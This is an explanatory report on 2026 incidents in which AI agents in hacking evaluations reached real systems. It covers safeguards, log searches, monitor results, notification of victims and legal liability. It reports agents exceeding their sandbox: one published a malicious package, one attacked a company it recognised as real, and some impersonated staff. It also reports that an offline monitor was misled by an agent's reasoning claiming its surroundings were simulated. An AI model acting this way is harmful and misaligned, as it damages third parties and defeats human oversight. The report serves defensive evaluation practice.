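False alarms can also disrupt long runs. A 34-hour run with a check every ten minutes has 204 checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of failing when the target is still the intended one, the harness will wrongly stop about 18% of runs. It could instead pause the agent after one failure, repeat the check a minute later, and end the run only if the second check also fails. If false alarms are independent, this reduces the share of wrongly stopped runs to about 0.02%. A network fault that lasts several minutes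 would still end the run.

Even with frequent checks, a target's address can change hands between a successful check and the agent's next action. An encrypted tunnel can remove most of this risk. The agent reaches the target through a connection that works only if the machine at the other end has the right private key. If the address passes to a stranger, their machine can't complete the connection, so it receives a few unreadable packets and none of the agent's commands. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its own infrastructure, where internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. A tunnel doesn't suit every exercise, especially if the agent is supposed to find the target on a public network.

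The tunnel and the identity checks also don't cover machines that aren't on the target list. A failed check would probably have ended the two Anthropic runs that lost their targets. The checks probably wouldn't have helped in the incidents with the malicious Python package and the invented company name, where the simulated targets seem to have stayed up. The harness would have needed to block all outgoing traffic except to the listed targets to keep those two models away from real systems.

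## Finding out afterwards and telling the people affected

If a harness lacks these controls, it may attack a stranger's machine and record the run as an ordinary failure. The testers then have to find the mistake in their records, which is difficult because a hacking test consists mostly of attacks. A burst of password guesses that would be a reason to call the security team on an office network is normal in a test, so the testers can recognize a stray attack only by its destination.

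Irregular compares finding incidents in its logs to finding a needle "in a highly suspicious haystack". It reports a rate of at most 1 incident in 10,000 simulations. Even at that rate, a reviewer would have to read the complete logs of about 30,000 randomly chosen simulations for a 95% chance of seeing an incident. Irregular is expanding its manual review but accepts that people alone can't read enough of the logs.

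### Anthropic's two searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it halted all hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

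Anthropic first used an AI agent to search the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and they included the January run in which an early Opus 4.6 attacked a third party. The testers had already been wrong about which environments were connected, so it was risky to rely on their beliefs about access when deciding what to search.

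The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, also included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). An automated filter kept the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP and web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. Claude found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else of similar severity.

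Finding all four again is encouraging, though Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The filter would probably also have kept a run against a stale address, but Claude might well have found nothing wrong with it, because the agent's actions would match its instructions.

| Case | When it happened | When the testers found it | When they told the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still out of reach on 30 July |
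| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| UK AISI's exercise | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | By the end of August |

Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, but the earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for at least six. AISI found out in three days because a network traffic alarm went off. According to The Record, AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages.

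### How monitors did on the recorded runs

Anthropic also ran several monitors over the records of the first three incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The other monitors had different purposes, and their results varied much more.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (real company) | Research model (neighbouring machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers for released models | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
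| Auto mode | Would have refused 66% of actions | Would have refused 55% of actions | Would have refused 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The classifiers' high scores are misleading because they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. Those flags were triggered only by the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so these classifiers would also stop legitimate hacking tests, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests.

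The offline monitor is a Claude model that reads finished transcripts, looking mainly for sabotage. A second filter checks what it flags. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the agent's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

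Removing the reasoning would have had the opposite effect on the research model's transcript. The monitor flagged none of the commands or results in that run and caught the incident only because the model eventually realised what it had done and wrote about it. Testers could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate anything either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

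Neither version seems well suited to a stale address, because both the agent's reasoning and its commands would look legitimate.

### Checking where the traffic went

A simpler check uses connection records instead of the agent's words. Equipment at the edge of the test network records the destination and time of every outgoing connection, and software compares each destination with the target inventory. A sealed exercise should produce no unlisted destinations, so even one is worth investigating.

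This check would probably have exposed all three incidents in the table above. Mythos 5 connected to PyPI and a series of email providers, Opus 4.7 to a real company's website, and the research model to thousands of unlisted addresses. But the log has to cover every machine that can reach the internet, because the research model's traffic left through other machines in the exercise.

Anthropic's automated filter was a rough version of this check, but it searched the text of transcripts. An address can appear in a transcript because the agent read it in a manual, even if the agent never connected to it. That may be one reason the filter kept about 1.3 million transcripts for every run that turned out to belong to an incident. A traffic log contains only real connections, so it should produce a much shorter list of runs to review. No one seems to have published a measurement of how well destination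 checks work on AI evaluations. AISI's alarm is the closest example, but it responded to data leaving through Tor and didn't compare destinations with a list.

Checking addresses against the target list alone would miss the error in the invented example, because 203.0.113.25 is on the list. The software also has to check whether the testing firm held the address at the time of each connection. The firm held it from 3 March to 12 June, so the software would flag every connection to it on 14 September.

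The firm would need to have saved those dates. AWS's CloudTrail service records when an account releases an address, but its default event history goes back only 90 days. The second team's run came 94 days after the release, so the record would be gone by then unless the firm had arranged to keep it longer.

If the target is a domain name, the log should also include the address each lookup returned, since the DNS record may have changed by the time anyone investigates. On shared hosting, it should include the name of the requested site as well. With these records, testers who discover that an address was released can find every run that contacted it afterwards.

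### What the affected organisation sees

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the activity themselves. Public machines receive so much hostile traffic that a test agent can easily go unnoticed. METR reports that in May 2026 attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR noticed the attempt, which failed, but a small company that doesn't monitor its logs might have missed it.

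An organisation that notices a break-in may still not know who is responsible. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites public reports that OpenAI took about a week after its agent escaped to realise that its own test was the source. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Similarly, before Mythos 5's package was removed from PyPI, automatic defences detected that it was malware but not that it came from a safety test.

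Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published an account of three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff. The events took place during an outside alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack, and involved a company called Trajectory Labs. The agents didn't access any private data. Impersonation can still cause trouble that a website's logs won't show, because the people it deceives may never visit the site.

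Epoch AI's summary doesn't mention an outdated address or domain name, so there is no good reason to count these events as infrastructure drift. Drift also seems a poor explanation for the impersonation. An agent with a stale address may think it is attacking a practice machine, but an agent posing as Epoch AI staff presumably knows which organisation it is dealing with.

Testers could make their traffic easier to trace. Researchers who scan the internet often use fixed source addresses, with DNS names that identify the project and a web page that gives contact details. A harness could send all outgoing traffic through such addresses. If test traffic reached an outside machine, its owner could then find out whom to contact. The testers would also have to keep control of the source addresses, or their contact details might end up attached to somebody else's traffic.

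### Who has to tell whom

When a partner runs the test, no single party has all the information. The developer may hold the transcripts while the partner holds the network logs and target records. The cloud provider knows which customer had the address, and that customer knows what was on the machine.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations itself, but a developer could also leave this to its testing partner. Either arrangement can work if the contract makes one party responsible. Otherwise, each may assume the other has sent the warning. Involving the partner may also help when it serves several developers. Models from more than one developer probably broke into the same business, and each developer could see only its own runs. Irregular says that organisations need to agree on a framework for sharing evidence, such as transcripts, before an incident happens.

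Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their contracts with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that spread from a vendor's systems to theirs. This is sensible for a company that uses AI agents, but it doesn't help the booking company in the invented example, which has no contract with anyone involved in the test. The firm also notes that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event.

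Testers may find it hard to work out whom to notify about a reassigned address. Public registration records for a cloud address usually list the provider rather than the customer, so the testers may have to ask the provider to forward a warning. They need to include the exact time of each connection, because the provider may have reassigned the address again since the test. The booking company would be easier to find because its name is on its portal.

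A useful warning also lists what the agent read, copied and changed, because the owner can't reliably undo changes it doesn't know about. In the known incidents, agents created accounts, altered settings and left behind a remote-control script. Lowenstein Sandler reports that AISI worked with GitHub, the platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left, suspend the account and notify affected users.

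Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data must generally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. If the booking company were in the EU, it would have these duties even though the testers caused the breach, and the 72 hours might start only when it received their warning.

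The testing firm might have duties of its own if patients' records had ended up in its transcripts. It would need to keep the transcripts as evidence, but would also have to limit who could read the records and how long it kept them. Similarly, when publishing its transcripts, Anthropic released the Mythos 5 one but initially held back the others to protect the affected organisations.

### Whether attacking the wrong target is illegal

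Criminal liability depends largely on what the testers knew. The basic hacking offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Under a 2022 policy, the US Department of Justice brings such charges only if the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

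A team that honestly believed it still held 203.0.113.25 would therefore have a reasonable defence in both countries. The defence would be much weaker if the team ran the test again after someone had told it about the new owner.

These laws apply to people and companies, so a model can't be a defendant. But Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, and a prosecutor might argue that this recognition counts as its operator's knowledge. The operator could reply that no human knew about the attack until months later. No court appears to have ruled on this.

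An honest mistake is less of a defence to a civil claim for negligence, because negligence depends on whether the testers took reasonable care. The machine's owner could point out that guidance for penetration testers already includes confirming who owns an address. The testers might answer that courts often limit compensation for purely financial losses.

US law also recognises trespass to chattels, a civil claim for interfering with someone's personal property. A mistake about who owns the property is generally no defence. However, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court required the owner of a computer system to show that the interference had damaged the system or impaired its functioning. An owner might be able to show this if an agent deleted accounts, but might not if it only read a few pages.

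These questions remain open after the 2026 incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when asked whether the affected organisations were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. The Record's later article, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, adds that none of the companies had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

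### What outsiders can check

Irregular's account drew criticism for leaving out the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He noted that it gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes. AISI's report on its own incident had given the number of unauthorised actions, the models involved and the times of detection.

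Woodward also argued that Irregular had offered three different explanations for the name collision: its staff had made an oversight, the real domain was obscure, and new domains appear all the time. Only the last is infrastructure drift, and Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would directly address only that one.

Irregular wrote in its post that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but didn't say when or who told them. The Record therefore went too far in reporting that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the affected third parties.

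On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem affected any clients beyond the three already known. Google confirmed its own case six weeks later, so the public list had been incomplete. Irregular also gave no date for its promised white paper on running such tests safely.

METR's independent investigation could answer more of these questions. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded METR's access for safety reviews in October. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the four incidents yet.

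METR published another assessment of Anthropic that month, but on much narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, though it did neither. Reviewers who rely only on a developer's report can criticise its reasoning, but they can't find a run that the developer's own search missed.
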